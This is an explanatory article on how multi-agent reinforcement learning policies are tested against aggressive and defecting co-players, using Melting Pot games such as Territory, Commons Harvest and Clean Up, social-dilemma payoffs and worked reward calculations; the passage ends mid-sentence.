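# Testing whether multi-agent reinforcement learning policies withstand aggressive and defecting agents

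## Aggression, defection and the parts of a robustness test

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several artificial agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent repeatedly receives an observation, chooses an action and collects a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that turns past observations into the next action, and training adjusts that rule to increase the total reward. A policy's success depends on what the other agents do, so policies trained together may score well with one another but badly with unfamiliar agents. Robustness tests measure this difference in score by introducing unfamiliar agents, including ones that attack, seize what others hold or live off others' work.

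One such test uses Territory: Rooms, a game in the Melting Pot suite that DeepMind released in 2021. Nine players start in separate rooms and earn reward from the resources they claim there. They can prosper by staying in their rooms, or they can break through the walls and shoot a neighbour, which permanently removes that player. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) trained nine policies together in this game with A3C, a standard learning algorithm. Playing together, the policies averaged 236.3 points each, which suggests that they divided the map mostly peacefully. When an aggressive stranger took the ninth place, the other eight players averaged 186.4. A single trained policy that joined eight such strangers averaged 27.3. Each algorithm had only one training run per game, so the exact figures are somewhat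 uncertain, but a fall from 236 to 27 is unlikely to be due to chance.

The training score does not show whether a group can still defend itself, because two groups can divide the map equally well even if only one of them can repel an invasion. Leibo and colleagues designed the scenario to expose a group that "forgot self-defense". Once every player in training is peaceful, being able to repel an invasion does not increase a policy's reward.

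### The game that a policy faces

The mathematical model behind these tests is the partially observable Markov game. It consists of a set of states (everything about the map at one moment), a set of actions for each player, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state once all players have acted, and a reward rule that gives each player a separate reward. The game is "Markov" because the transition probabilities depend only on the present state and the players' joint action, and "partially observable" because each player sees only part of the state. In most Melting Pot games, a player sees a window of 11 by 11 squares, with nine rows in front of it and one behind, so it cannot see an attacker approaching from behind until the attacker is adjacent. Players are not told the rules and discover them by exploring.

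A policy uses a player's whole history of observations and actions to assign a probability to each possible next action. The player's return is its expected total reward over an episode, which lasts 1,000 steps in most of these games. Training algorithms usually discount later rewards a little; the Melting Pot agents used a factor of 0.99 per step.

In self-play, the learning policies train only with one another, and each adapts to the rest. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, state the usual objective, which is that each agent seeks the policy that maximises its expected return given the policies of the others. A policy that achieves this maximum is a best response to those particular policies.

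In the two-player game Coins, no fixed rule about coin colours is best against every partner. A player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but the partner loses 2 points if the coin is in the partner's colour. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022), which describes the enlarged second version of the suite, pairs the tested policy with several kinds of partner. If the partner always takes only coins of its own colour, or always takes every coin, the best response is to take every coin. Another partner is a reciprocator, a player that cooperates on condition that others do. If the tested policy takes a single coin of the reciprocator's colour, the reciprocator takes coins of both colours for the next 100 steps, so the best response is to leave its coins alone.

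A change of co-player changes the environment in a precise sense. Suppose that the other players choose their joint action b in state s with probability g(b | s), and that the game's transition rule is Pr. A policy that takes action a then faces the transition rule

Pr′(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b g(b | s) · Pr(s′ | s, a, b).

Replacing the other players' policies, g, changes both Pr′ and the player's expected rewards, so the policy is in effect playing a different game, even though the map and the physics, which are part of Pr, stay the same. If the other players have memory, the state must include it, but the argument is the same. During self-play, g changes as the others learn. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) describes this as a non-stationary environment from each learner's point of view. At test time g is fixed, but it may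 be far from any g that occurred in training.

To help interpret the Territory scores, Leibo and colleagues also trained exploiters, agents that learn directly on one test scenario and so give a rough estimate of the best response to it. Against the eight aggressors, the exploiter averaged 273.4, ten times the self-play policy's score, so plenty of reward was available and the policy had the wrong response. With a lone aggressor, the exploiter averaged 203.8. By that estimate, about two thirds of the fall from 236.3 to 186.4 reflects a harder situation, and the remaining third reflects a weakness in the policies.

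### Greed, fear and dilemmas that unfold over time

Some unfamiliar players do harm without firing a shot, because the reward rules tempt them to. In a social dilemma each player gains by defecting, yet all do worse if all defect. The standard two-player version has four payoffs. Both players receive the reward R if both cooperate and the punishment P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector takes the temptation payoff T and the cooperator is left with the sucker's payoff S. Leibo and colleagues (2017) require four conditions:

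- R > P, so that mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
- R > S, so that mutual cooperation beats being the only cooperator.
- 2R > T + S, so that steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
- T > R or P > S, or both.

The last condition contains the two motives for defecting. Greed is present when T > R, meaning that a player facing a cooperator earns more by exploiting it. Fear is present when P > S, meaning that a player facing a defector loses less by defecting too. Both words refer to these differences between payoffs, not to emotions, and *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, a paper on cooperation among organisations, uses them only in this sense. In the payoffs that Leibo and colleagues use, the three classic games combine the motives differently.

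| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

The fear column matters most for a robustness test. A committed defector lowers a cooperating policy's payoff from R to S, and the sign of P − S determines what the policy should do next. It does better by defecting too in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, but by cooperating in Chicken, where two defectors get nothing. A policy that always retaliates would therefore look sensible in the first two games but do badly in Chicken. Pairing the policy with an unconditional cooperator tests greed instead, by giving it someone to exploit.

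Leibo and colleagues argued in 2017 that cooperation in most real dilemmas is a property of a whole course of behaviour, rather than a single move as in a payoff table. It comes in degrees, and players decide on incomplete information, though they can partly see what the others are starting to do. A dilemma is sequential when it has this extended form and still reduces to the same four inequalities. To check, the researcher picks one set of policies that count as cooperative and another that count as defecting, plays them against each other in every combination, and averages the returns to estimate R, S, T and P. If the estimates satisfy the inequalities from some state of the game, the game is a sequential social dilemma. Because behaviour is graded, the two sets need cut-off values on some measure of conduct, and policies between the cut-offs belong to neither set.

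Demir and colleagues extend the definition to asymmetric games, in which players can have different payoffs. In their example, one prisoner's earlier conviction adds five years to every possible sentence. Both prisoners still face the dilemma, but their raw payoffs no longer show who cooperated. They find that methods that reward agents for equal outcomes can penalise a full cooperator or push the worse-off agent to defect in such games.

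### Why aggression and defection need separate names

The 2017 experiments of Leibo and colleagues included a game, Gathering, in which two players collect apples and can fire a beam. Two hits remove the target for a while. Firing earns no reward and is useful only for keeping a rival away from the apples. The researchers used frequent firing as their measure of defection, which was reasonable because the apples always grow back and no player can ruin the supply. Aggression and defection were therefore the same behaviour in Gathering, but they differ in games where a player can also defect by taking so much that the resource is damaged.

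Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) built such a game in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. Apples regrow faster when other apples are nearby, and a patch stripped bare never recovers. The researchers measured peace (how much of the time agents stay in play, untouched by the beam) separately from sustainability (how late into the episode agents are still collecting apples). Early in training, the agents stopped firing and peace rose. Then they became efficient harvesters and emptied the map, until they were collecting less than half of what they had collected when acting at random. Later, they began firing at one another again. Peace declined, but sustainability and total harvest recovered to slightly above where they had started. Each hit removed an agent for 25 steps, so fewer agents were harvesting at any moment. When the researchers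 disabled the beam, the learned policies were much less sustainable.

They also ran a version in which only one of twelve agents could fire. That agent took over a small area, kept the others out, harvested sustainably there and earned a higher return than the rest. It was an aggressor under the definition of aggression as directly harming or displacing another player. Its harvesting was not defection, defined as taking an individually profitable action that lowers the group's return, though keeping the others out may have been.

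Attacking and over-harvesting thus vary independently, which gives four kinds of co-player. Agapiou and colleagues provide three of them in Commons Harvest, a family of Melting Pot games with the same apple rule. In Melting Pot, firing the beam is called zapping.

An agent that attacks and over-harvests threatens both the other players and the supply they harvest. In one scenario, two such agents join five tested players on an open map. The tested players have to limit their own harvesting and keep the two agents off the patches, which is difficult because those agents are practised at dodging.

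An agent that attacks but harvests sustainably appears on a map where the apples grow in rooms with a single entrance. If it gains control of a room, it guards the entrance and leaves enough apples for the stock to regrow, but the agents it shuts out lose heavily.

Agapiou and colleagues trained a pacifist bot by penalising it for zapping. It never zaps, but it over-harvests, emptying patches like any other self-interested agent on the open map. A group that responds only to attacks would not stop it. Agapiou and colleagues recommend zapping the bot whenever it comes too close to a patch, so in this scenario the aggressive move protects the common resource.

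The fourth kind of agent would be a pacifist that harvests sustainably, but none of the Commons Harvest scenarios in Melting Pot 2.0 includes one. A likely reason is that self-interested learners in these games learn to spare the apples only once they can keep rivals out, which requires the beam. Without a sustainable pacifist in the test, a policy that zaps every stranger on sight could look well defended against the other three kinds. Only a harmless stranger would reveal the damage such a policy does, and the damage would appear in the stranger's return rather than the policy's own.

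### Substrate plus background population

Leibo and colleagues build every test, which they call a scenario, by combining a substrate with a background population. The substrate is the environment without its agents: the map, the objects, the physics, the available actions and the reward rules. The policies under test are the focal population. The background population consists of co-players, called bots, that the focal population meets only at test time. Each scenario also fixes which player slots each population fills. The program then draws a policy for every slot independently, so the focal population cannot rely on a prearranged division of labour.

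Developers may train in the substrate however and as much as they like, but not against the bots, just as image recognition researchers keep test photographs out of the training set. The test is also zero-shot, meaning that the focal policies stop learning once it begins. A policy may still adjust its behaviour to what it observes, but it must already have that ability when the test starts.

Keeping the substrate fixed helps isolate the social part of the problem. In *Melting Pot*, the announcement of the suite, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) distinguish variation in the physical environment, such as weather or lighting, from variation in the behaviour of other individuals, which they consider at least as important and much less studied. If the score drops even though the map and rules are familiar, the co-players are the cause. However, an aggressor that knocks down walls can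 create map layouts that the focal policies never encountered in training, so part of what looks like a social failure may be unfamiliarity with the terrain.

In resident mode the focal players are the majority, usually to test whether their way of cooperating survives a few outsiders. In visitor mode they are the minority, often a single player, and have to cope with whatever the bots do. The two Territory tests used one mode each. Some scenarios split the slots evenly, and others use no bots and fill every slot with copies of one focal policy, to see what happens if everyone behaves that way.

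Leibo and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car company to explain why a developer needs both modes. The company trains a population of driving policies and releases them. At first its cars may be a small minority among human drivers and rival manufacturers' vehicles, but if they sell well they may soon be most of the traffic. The proportion could also change from one day to the next if a competitor recalls its cars or a government bans human driving. The announcement of the suite notes that roads can also be a social dilemma, because every car has a reason to get its own passenger there fastest, and the result can be congestion that slows everyone. The company controls how its own cars drive but not the mix of traffic they will meet, so it cannot simply train for the right mix.

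### Three meanings of robustness

"Robust" can mean at least three things in this setting, and a policy may satisfy one of them while failing another.

The Territory scores measure one kind of robustness, whether a policy keeps its own return when its co-players change. Interpreting them depends on the score used for comparison, since part of a drop from the self-play score may be unavoidable, as it was with the lone aggressor. The absence of a drop can also mislead, because a policy that earns nothing in self-play has no return to lose. In Clean Up, a seven-player game in which apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clean a river, Leibo and colleagues found that self-interested policies trained with the V-MPO algorithm averaged 0.0 both in self-play and when three free riders joined four of them.

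Robustness may also mean that the group keeps cooperating. Policies trained in Clean Up with the same algorithm, but on the group's average reward, did learn to cooperate. They earned 188.6 each in self-play but only 28.4 with the three free riders present. The cleaners may have given up, or they may have kept cleaning while the free riders ate the apples. Distinguishing between these would require a record of who cleaned the river.

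The most demanding meaning is that no opponent can exploit the policy, even one designed to do so. This depends on the policy's worst return over all possible opponents, whereas a scenario measures its average return over a few. This standard can conflict with cooperation. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs above, a player that always defects is sure of at least 1, while a player that always cooperates may get 0. Yet a group of defectors earns 1 each, where cooperators would earn 3. Testing against a fixed set of bots can prove that a policy is exploitable, but not that it is unexploitable, because the set may not include the opponent that would beat it.

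## What the environment lets an aggressor do and others do in reply

The rules of the substrate limit what an opponent can do to a policy and how the policy can respond. If one hit permanently removes a player from the game, a policy cannot learn to recover from a hit. If a hit barely reduces a player's reward, ignoring it may be the right response. The rules also influence how aggressive the other players become, because agents that learn from reward tend to attack only where attacking increases it. A 2017 experiment with Gathering, the two-player apple game, is an early demonstration.

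### Gathering: scarce apples and long removals

In Gathering, Leibo and colleagues varied how long an eaten apple takes to reappear, which determines how scarce apples are, and how long a player stays out of the game after two hits from the beam. An apple is worth 1 point, and the beam travels in a straight line in the direction the player is facing. The researchers measured aggressiveness by dividing the number of times an agent fired by the time both agents were in play.

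After 40 million training steps, agents fired often where apples were scarce or removed agents stayed out for a long time, and less often where apples were plentiful and removed agents returned quickly. These differences appeared early and mostly persisted, and later changes in the firing rate were almost always increases. An agent gains more from being alone with the apples when that time lasts longer and when there are too few apples for two, which explains the pattern. When apples reappeared very quickly, one agent could not have eaten them all, and agents did not learn to attack.

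The researchers also varied the agents. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards attacked more, probably because the benefit of removing a rival comes only later. Agents with larger neural networks also attacked more. Hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than collecting apples, which an agent can do while almost ignoring the other player. Agents that learned from a larger store of past experience attacked less. Leibo and colleagues suggest that extra experience of the rival helps more with dodging the beam than with aiming it. If so, agents learn to evade by being shot at, and a policy has little opportunity to learn this once its training partners have stopped shooting.

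The firing rate is a flawed measure of aggression because it counts shots rather than hits and does not distinguish the player that started a fight from the one that fired back. In Gathering, firing back is often the better reply. Two aggressive agents typically take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while an agent that never fires at an aggressor gets none. A policy that had learned to defend itself would therefore look aggressive by this measure.

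Lengthening the removal time gives the attacker more to gain and the victim more to lose, so a researcher who lengthens it to make attacks more damaging will probably also train more aggressive agents. Later users of the game chose their own values. In *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018), for example, two hits remove a player for 20 frames. Results from two versions of Gathering are comparable only if these settings match. The 2017 agents were very small by later standards, with two hidden layers of 32 units, so their behaviour is better evidence about the game's incentives than about what a more capable learner would do.

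### What a hit costs

The rules for zapping differ between Melting Pot games. The table below gives the rules that Agapiou and colleagues describe for five games, with Gathering for comparison.

| Game | First hit | Second hit | Further loss to the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering | No effect | Out for a time that the researcher sets | None |
| Clean Up | Out for 50 steps | Not needed | None |
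| Allelopathic Harvest | Frozen for 25 steps and marked | Out for 25 steps, if it comes within 50 steps | 10 points |
| Territory | No effect stated | Out for good | All claimed walls |
| Hidden Agenda | Frozen for the rest of the episode | Not needed | Its team moves closer to defeat |
| Predator-Prey (a bite, not a beam) | Out for 200 steps | Not needed | None |

Clean Up has one of the mildest rules. The victim is out for 50 steps, or 5% of a 1,000-step episode, and returns with the same options as before. It can avoid the attacker, shoot back, or carry on as before, and it has time to try more than one. The group may lose more than the victim does, because the river gets dirtier while a cleaner is out.

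In Allelopathic Harvest, sixteen players plant and eat berries of three colours on a map with 348 plants. A ripe berry in a player's favourite colour is worth 2 points and any other ripe berry is worth 1. At each step, an unripe berry ripens with probability 0.000005 × b, where b is the number of plants of the same colour. Everyone therefore harvests most if the group agrees on one colour, but by default eight players prefer red and eight prefer green. They can use the beam to punish players who plant the wrong colour, or to drive rivals away from ripe berries.

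Under the ripening rule, at most about 0.6 berries ripen per step across the whole map, even if all 348 plants have the same colour. That is about 0.04 berries per step for each of the sixteen players, so an average player who misses 25 steps loses about one berry, worth at most 2 points. The 10-point penalty is at least five times as large, so a learner has a strong reason to avoid a second hit but only a weak reason to avoid the first.

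The victim may not be able to avoid the second hit, however. The first hit freezes it for 25 steps, and the attacker can fire again after 4. Agapiou and colleagues mention no protection for a frozen player, so an attacker with a clear line of fire can probably land both hits before the victim moves. A policy can learn to stay out of the beam's path, and other players can learn to drive the attacker off, but a frozen victim can't defend itself. The attacker decides whether the victim gets a warning or a heavy penalty.

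An attacker loses very little by firing in either game, only the step it uses and, in Allelopathic Harvest, the wait that follows. Neither game deducts points for attacking, so any deterrent has to come from the other players.

### Territory: damage that nobody can undo

In Territory, players earn reward by claiming walls. A player claims a wall by touching it with a paintbrush or by flinging paint up to two squares ahead. The wall starts to yield reward once the paint dries, which takes 25 steps. Each dry wall yields reward at random at a rate of 0.01 per step, so 100 dry walls would yield about 1 point per step.

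The mildest way to attack is to paint over a neighbour's wall. The owner can paint it back, but each repainting restarts the 25-step drying time. If two players keep repainting a wall at intervals shorter than 25 steps, it never dries and neither earns anything from it. A player can also fling paint through a double wall and claim the side facing its neighbour, which Agapiou and colleagues regard as somewhat aggressive, though less so than shooting.

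Shooting does permanent damage. Two hits destroy a wall and leave open floor. Two hits on a player remove it for the rest of the episode, and all its walls become unclaimed. The removed player cannot retaliate or change its approach, so any defence has to work before the second hit. It may have to work before the first, because the documentation for *Territory*, a version of the game for the PettingZoo programming interface, describes the first hit as freezing the player. Agapiou and colleagues do not mention a freeze in this game, so the original may differ.

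An invader that breaks through a wall at step 300 also forgoes the 7 points that wall would have been expected to yield over the remaining 700 steps. This is a small loss if there are twenty walls to take on the other side. A bigger risk is that the invader leaves its own walls undefended. Agapiou and colleagues describe how a conflict can then spread, because the neighbours have a reason to move into the space the invader left, which exposes their own territory in turn.

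The three maps share these rules but differ in which replies are practical.

- In Rooms, nine players start in separate rooms. Agapiou and colleagues recommend defence against an aggressor and do not mention flight, presumably because every nearby room already has an occupant. The PettingZoo documentation describes the map as wrapping around at its edges, so a player cannot protect itself by backing into a corner of the map. An invader can come from any side, and a player sees only one row behind it. It does have its walls, since an invader must spend two shots on one before it can enter.
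- In Open, nine players start close together, some distance from any wall. An aggressor can attack before anyone has claimed anything. The victim has nothing to lose at that point except its place in the game, and it may do best to run for unclaimed walls elsewhere. Agapiou and colleagues suggest either defence or flight here, depending on whether leaving is safe and free walls remain.
- In Inside Out, five players start around the outside of a maze of walls and paint their way inwards. The maze differs in every episode, so a policy cannot memorise a good border or an escape route. It has to work out during the episode where its neighbours will stop. Fleeing to an unoccupied part of the maze is again possible.

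A policy trains on one map at a time, so a good result against an aggressor in Rooms is no evidence that a policy trained by the same method on Open would leave when it should.

### When to fight and when to flee

This example applies the Territory rules above to invented events to show how much the removal rule matters. A player paints 20 walls at step 100 of a 1,000-step episode. The walls dry at step 125 and then earn a total of 0.2 points per step. At step 300 an aggressor attacks. If the player flees, it loses all 20 walls but paints 8 free ones at step 350, which dry at step 375. The last row of the table shows a milder rule, not used in Territory, under which the player sits out 50 steps without earning points but keeps its walls.

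| What happens | Calculation | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody attacks | 20 × 0.01 × 875 | 175 |
| The aggressor removes the player for good at step 300 | 20 × 0.01 × 175 | 35 |
| The player flees at step 300 and starts again | 35 + 8 × 0.01 × 625 | 85 |
| The player is out for 50 steps and its walls stay intact | 20 × 0.01 × 825 | 165 |

Suppose that the player could also fight, with probability q of driving the aggressor off and keeping everything, but would be permanently removed if it lost. Its expected reward from fighting is then 35 + 140q, which is more than the 85 from fleeing only if q is above about 0.36. Under the milder rule, even a player certain to lose the fight would keep 165, so in this example the player has a reason to learn to flee only if removal is permanent.

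The right choice also changes during the episode. If the attack comes at step 800 instead, the 8 new walls produce reward for only 125 steps and earn 10 points, while keeping the old walls is worth another 40. Fighting is now better if q is above 0.25. A policy that fled every attack would therefore flee too often late in the episode, and one that never fled would lose too much early on. The best response also depends on how many free walls are left, which the agent can estimate only from what it has observed of the map.

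The drying time matters in the same way. In the 2021 version, Leibo and colleagues made players wait 100 steps before a claimed wall produced reward. With that delay, the undisturbed player in the example would expect 160 points and the fleeing player 64. Their description also implies that one hit removed a player, whereas the 2022 version requires two. The policies whose scores fell when aggressors joined Territory: Rooms played the 2021 version, which left less margin for error than the 2022 version does, so scores from the two do not measure quite the same skill.

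Leibo and colleagues labelled 12 of the 21 games in the original suite reversible, including Clean Up and Allelopathic Harvest, and the other nine irreversible, including Territory and Commons Harvest. They offered the labels only as a rough guide. The relevant property for a test of resistance to aggression is whether the attack itself is reversible. In Commons Harvest, a zapped player comes back, but if another player strips an apple patch bare in the meantime, the patch does not grow back.

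### Positions that a player can hold

Some maps give the defender an advantage. In Commons Harvest: Closed, where the apple rooms have single entrances, one player can guard a room by watching one corridor. If the other bots never zap, the defender mostly needs to notice them in time. A defender facing bots that zap may lose its room, but it returns to the game and can try several times to get back in, each time going past whoever now holds the corridor.

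Commons Harvest: Partnership has an apple area with two entrances. One player cannot guard both, so it depends on a partner to guard the other and to leave enough apples for more to regrow. A player zapped out of the area always reappears outside it and must pass an entrance to return, where an occupant can easily zap it again. Although the removal is temporary under the rules, the victim may lose its position for the rest of the episode. A policy's score on this map therefore reflects its partner's competence as well as its own, particularly in the scenario where a lone focal player must rely on an unfamiliar partner.

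In Paintball, two teams can improve their position by painting the ground with their beams. A player standing on its own team's colour can build up its health to 3 instead of the usual 2, while the other team's colour reduces it to 1 and blocks its path. A policy can therefore learn to defend a base by painting the ground around it before any enemy arrives. This defence may not be enough in King of the Hill, where Agapiou and colleagues include bots that enter the opposing base and shoot players as soon as they reappear, so coming back quickly is of little use.

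A player can sometimes keep a rival away without injuring it. Factory of the Commons has actions for grappling and shoving, and Agapiou and colleagues suggest that focal players use them to keep a wasteful visitor from the remaining raw material. This is aggression in the sense that it displaces another player, but the visitor can walk straight back, so the defender has to keep blocking it. In Territory, the defender would need to win only once.

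### Recognising an attacker

A policy can respond selectively to an attacker only if it can identify the attacker. In Territory, every player has its own colour, so a repainted wall shows who took it. But an aggressor looks like any other neighbour until its first attack, and a policy that waits for proof may be hit before it responds. A policy that shoots first avoids that risk but also fights players who would have left it alone.

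In Allelopathic Harvest, players can see more of what others have done. A player takes on the colour of the berry it last planted and may turn white when it eats, so the others have some evidence of who plants what and who only eats. The mark left by the beam is easier to misread because it appears on the player who was hit, not the one who fired. If the group uses the beam only to punish, a marked player is probably an offender. But if an aggressor joins and shoots cooperative players, its victims carry the marks, and a policy that learned in training to treat marked players as offenders may punish them. Whether trained policies read marks this way is an empirical question.

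Hidden Agenda conceals the attacker's identity. Four crewmates collect gems while one impostor, the only player who knows everyone's role, tries to freeze them with a beam. The crewmates win by depositing 32 gems or by voting the impostor out, and the impostor wins when only one crewmate is still active. Crewmates have no weapon, but they can run and vote. A vote begins after 200 steps, or sooner if the impostor fires in view of a player it does not freeze. Players then have 25 steps to vote and can see one another's votes. A simple majority removes a player.

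The impostor risks nothing by attacking out of sight, but it may lose the game if a crewmate sees the attack. Crewmates can make attacks riskier by staying where they can see one another, although they then collect gems more slowly. To remove the impostor, a witness needs votes from players who saw nothing and can judge only by how the others vote. A group that trained together may have learned voting habits that get the impostor removed, but those habits may fail when two of the crewmates are strangers, as in one of the test scenarios.

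### Safety in numbers

In Predator-Prey, predators eat prey, and prey eat apples and acorns. Prey cannot hurt predators, but the rules let them protect one another as a group. When a predator tries to eat one of the prey, the program counts the other prey within a radius of 3, excluding any that are eating an acorn. If the prey outnumber the predators within that radius, the attempt fails.

The herd size prey need to be safe depends on how many predators gather around them. In the main test on the Open map, ten focal prey face three predators. If all three close in, the threatened animal needs four others nearby, assuming the count excludes the target itself, as the description suggests. A herd of five is then safe, and the ten prey could form two such herds. On the other three maps, eight focal prey face five predators. If all five close in, the target needs six others nearby, so seven of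 the eight prey must stay within reach of one another to be safe.

A prey that leaves the herd is more likely to reach food first, which discourages staying together. An apple is worth 1 point and takes no time to eat, while an acorn is worth 18, but the eater cannot move for a long time and stops counting as a protector. When all eight prey are together and all five predators are close, one prey can eat an acorn safely. If two eat at the same time, each of the remaining six has only five protectors, which is not enough. Every prey has an incentive to eat acorns, but doing so puts the rest of the herd at greater risk.

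Prey can also flee. Only prey can enter tall grass, though predators can reach one square over its edge. Predators have a higher top speed but tire sooner, and a coloured bar above every player shows whether it still has the stamina to run. A policy can learn to leave cover when the bars of nearby predators are red. How well prey can escape depends on the map. Alley Hunt is a maze with dead ends where predators can trap their prey. In Random Forest, no patch of grass is large enough to be fully safe and acorns are the only food, so prey have to take risks to eat.

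Where safe grass is available, a single prey can do well by carrying acorns there and eating them out of reach. Agapiou and colleagues describe this as a fairly individualistic strategy. A good score on Open could therefore mean that the prey learned to protect one another or that each learned to look after itself. The distances between the prey during attacks would show which they had learned. A lone focal prey among unfamiliar prey can join a herd only if the others form one.

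### Games with nothing to repel

Some substrates have no attack. Coins, for example, has no beam, and its two players cannot keep each other away from the coins by force. A player whose partner takes the wrong coins can respond only by doing the same, so the game cannot test whether a policy can protect what it has, guard an entrance or get away.

In Boat Race, two players share each boat and cannot leave their seats until they reach the other bank. If one paddles while the other flails, the boat moves slowly and the paddler loses 0.5 points. The paddler's only reply during the crossing is to stop paddling. Players can defend themselves better in the 75 steps before each race, when they choose partners. A policy can learn to remember who flailed and avoid that player next time, which protects it in a very different way from repelling an invader.

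Collaborative Cooking, in which players prepare and deliver soup, has no attack either, but a partner can still cause trouble by refusing to help. On three of the two-player maps, Agapiou and colleagues pair the focal player with a bot that never moves. The focal player can still finish the dish alone, so a policy that adapts can score higher than one that keeps waiting. On the Forced Coordination map, one player has the ingredients and the other has the cooking pots, so neither can complete a dish alone. Agapiou and colleagues include no motionless partner on that map. With such a partner, no policy could deliver any soup, so all policies would score the same.

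## Shared resources, public goods and payoff matrices as tests against defectors

A player can ruin a cooperative group by taking too much or doing no work, even if it never fires a beam. The other players' options depend on how defection causes harm in that substrate. If they share a stock of apples, they can keep the defector away from it. If they share a chore, they can punish the defector or do the work themselves. If they meet in pairs, they can stop cooperating with the defector or find a better partner. The right response in one substrate may be the worst in another, so a policy that copes with over-harvesters may still fail against free riders.

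### Commons Harvest and the last apples in a patch

In Commons Harvest, an apple is worth 1 point, and the chance that it regrows depends on how many apples are left within 2 squares. Agapiou and colleagues give this chance per step, so if it stays at p, the average wait is 1/p steps.

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more | 0.025 | 40 steps |
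| Two | 0.005 | 200 steps |
| One | 0.001 | 1,000 steps |
| None | 0 | Never |

Suppose four apples stand in a two-by-two square, far from any others. A player that eats one and leaves three gets a replacement after 40 steps on average. By eating only the replacements, it can collect about 25 apples in 1,000 steps. If it eats two, each empty square has only two neighbouring apples and takes about 200 steps to refill. If it eats all four, it gets 4 points and no more apples grow there. A player on its own therefore scores more by eating one at a time, and Perolat and colleagues found that a lone agent nearly learned the best sustainable way to harvest its map.

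The calculation changes when another player is present. Suppose three apples are left and another player will strip the patch k steps from now. Eating the three apples at once earns 3 points, while holding back yields about 0.025k replacement apples before the patch is stripped. Holding back therefore earns more only if the patch is safe for more than about 120 steps, and the fear motive is the risk that it isn't. A policy that meets an over-harvester can race it for the remaining apples, which depletes the patch sooner, or protect the patch by keeping the over-harvester away.

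In the 2017 version of the game, Perolat and colleagues set the chance of regrowth per step at 0.01 with one or two apples nearby, 0.05 with three or four, and 0.1 with more. A square with one neighbouring apple therefore refilled in 100 steps on average, ten times faster than in Melting Pot 2.0. A policy that usually leaves a single apple behind would do tolerably under the 2017 rates but badly under those in Melting Pot 2.0, even with no other agents on the map.

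### How many players it takes to guard the apples

The three Commons Harvest maps differ mainly in how hard it is to keep a defector out. Guarding a room takes one player on Closed and two on Partnership. Open has no rooms, so no single position protects a patch, and players have to drive off anyone who comes too close.

Agapiou and colleagues point out that a guarded room turns a hard multi-agent problem into several easy single-agent ones. Once a player has a room to itself, it can leave three apples unpicked and count on finding them there later, so a policy can do well on Closed without any ability to trust or restrain a companion. It still needs that ability on Partnership, because the second guard can strip the patches itself.

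Perolat and colleagues tested how walls affect a group of twelve learning agents that could all fire the beam. Their basic map had four walled regions with one entrance each. They compared it with a map whose regions had two extra entrances, a map without the inner walls, and a single-entrance map on which one region had denser and so faster-growing apples. They measured equality as one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of how unevenly a total is divided. Returns were more unequal on maps where agents could exclude others more easily. On the single-entrance maps, the first agent to learn to guard a region took most of the reward for a long time. The others eventually caught up on the basic map, but not on the map with the richer region. Learning first gave agents no such advantage on the maps with extra entrances or no inner walls.

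Exclusion thus protects the apples partly by keeping most players away from them, and those players may include other cooperators. Agapiou and colleagues accept that taking turns could produce as large a harvest with less inequality, but they have never seen agents learn to take turns. Their main score is the average over the focal players, so the fairer arrangement would not score higher.

A player can also protect a resource by hiding it. In Factory of the Commons, machines turn a limited supply of blue cubes into apples. One kind of machine returns the cube, while another uses it up. Agapiou and colleagues suggest that a lone focal player among wasteful bots should keep a cube for itself and use the machine that returns it, out of the bots' sight.

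### Clean Up and the cost of going on strike

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) distinguish two kinds of group dilemma in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. In a commons dilemma, such as Commons Harvest, players are tempted to use up a shared resource. In a public goods dilemma, such as Clean Up, someone has to make a personal sacrifice to provide the resource. Apples in Clean Up are again worth 1 point each, but they grow more slowly as waste in the river increases, and stop growing beyond a threshold. (Agapiou and colleagues mistakenly reverse this relation at one point.) In Hughes and colleagues' version, each episode starts just past the threshold, so no one can eat apples until someone cleans the river.

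A free rider in Clean Up eats apples and leaves others to clean the river. Because it doesn't damage the river, the group can carry on without its help as long as enough cleaners remain. According to Agapiou and colleagues, apples grow fastest when two players clean at the same time. A harder problem than the lost help is that the free riders are in the orchard, where they can eat the apples, while the cleaners are at the river. When three free riders join four focal players, Agapiou and colleagues suggest that all four focal players clean together, so that more apples grow than the free riders can eat before the cleaners get back.

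If the cleaners stop work to punish a free rider, the river fills with pollution and the apples stop growing for everyone. The strike may still be worthwhile if the free rider starts cleaning in response, but a bot that never cleans will not, and the cleaners lose their whole harvest without changing its behavior. A policy that learned to answer defection with defection can therefore ruin its own group's harvest, even though enough players were willing to clean.

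The cleaners can also punish free riders with a beam, whose effect depends on the version of the game. In the 2018 version, it imposes a fine. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022), which uses the same rules, reports that the target loses 50 points and the punisher loses 1. A fine leaves the free rider in the orchard, so it helps the group only if the free rider changes its behaviour. Against a bot that ignores fines, the punisher loses a point with each shot and saves no apples. Melting Pot's beam instead removes the target temporarily, which leaves more apples for the others even if the bot learns nothing from it. Perolat and colleagues similarly preferred removal in their own game because it affects what happens in the game and not only the scores.

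Hughes and colleagues studied punishment among agents that were all still learning. They gave some agents an aversion to inequality by changing the reward used in training. In its simplest form, player i in a group of N has the utility

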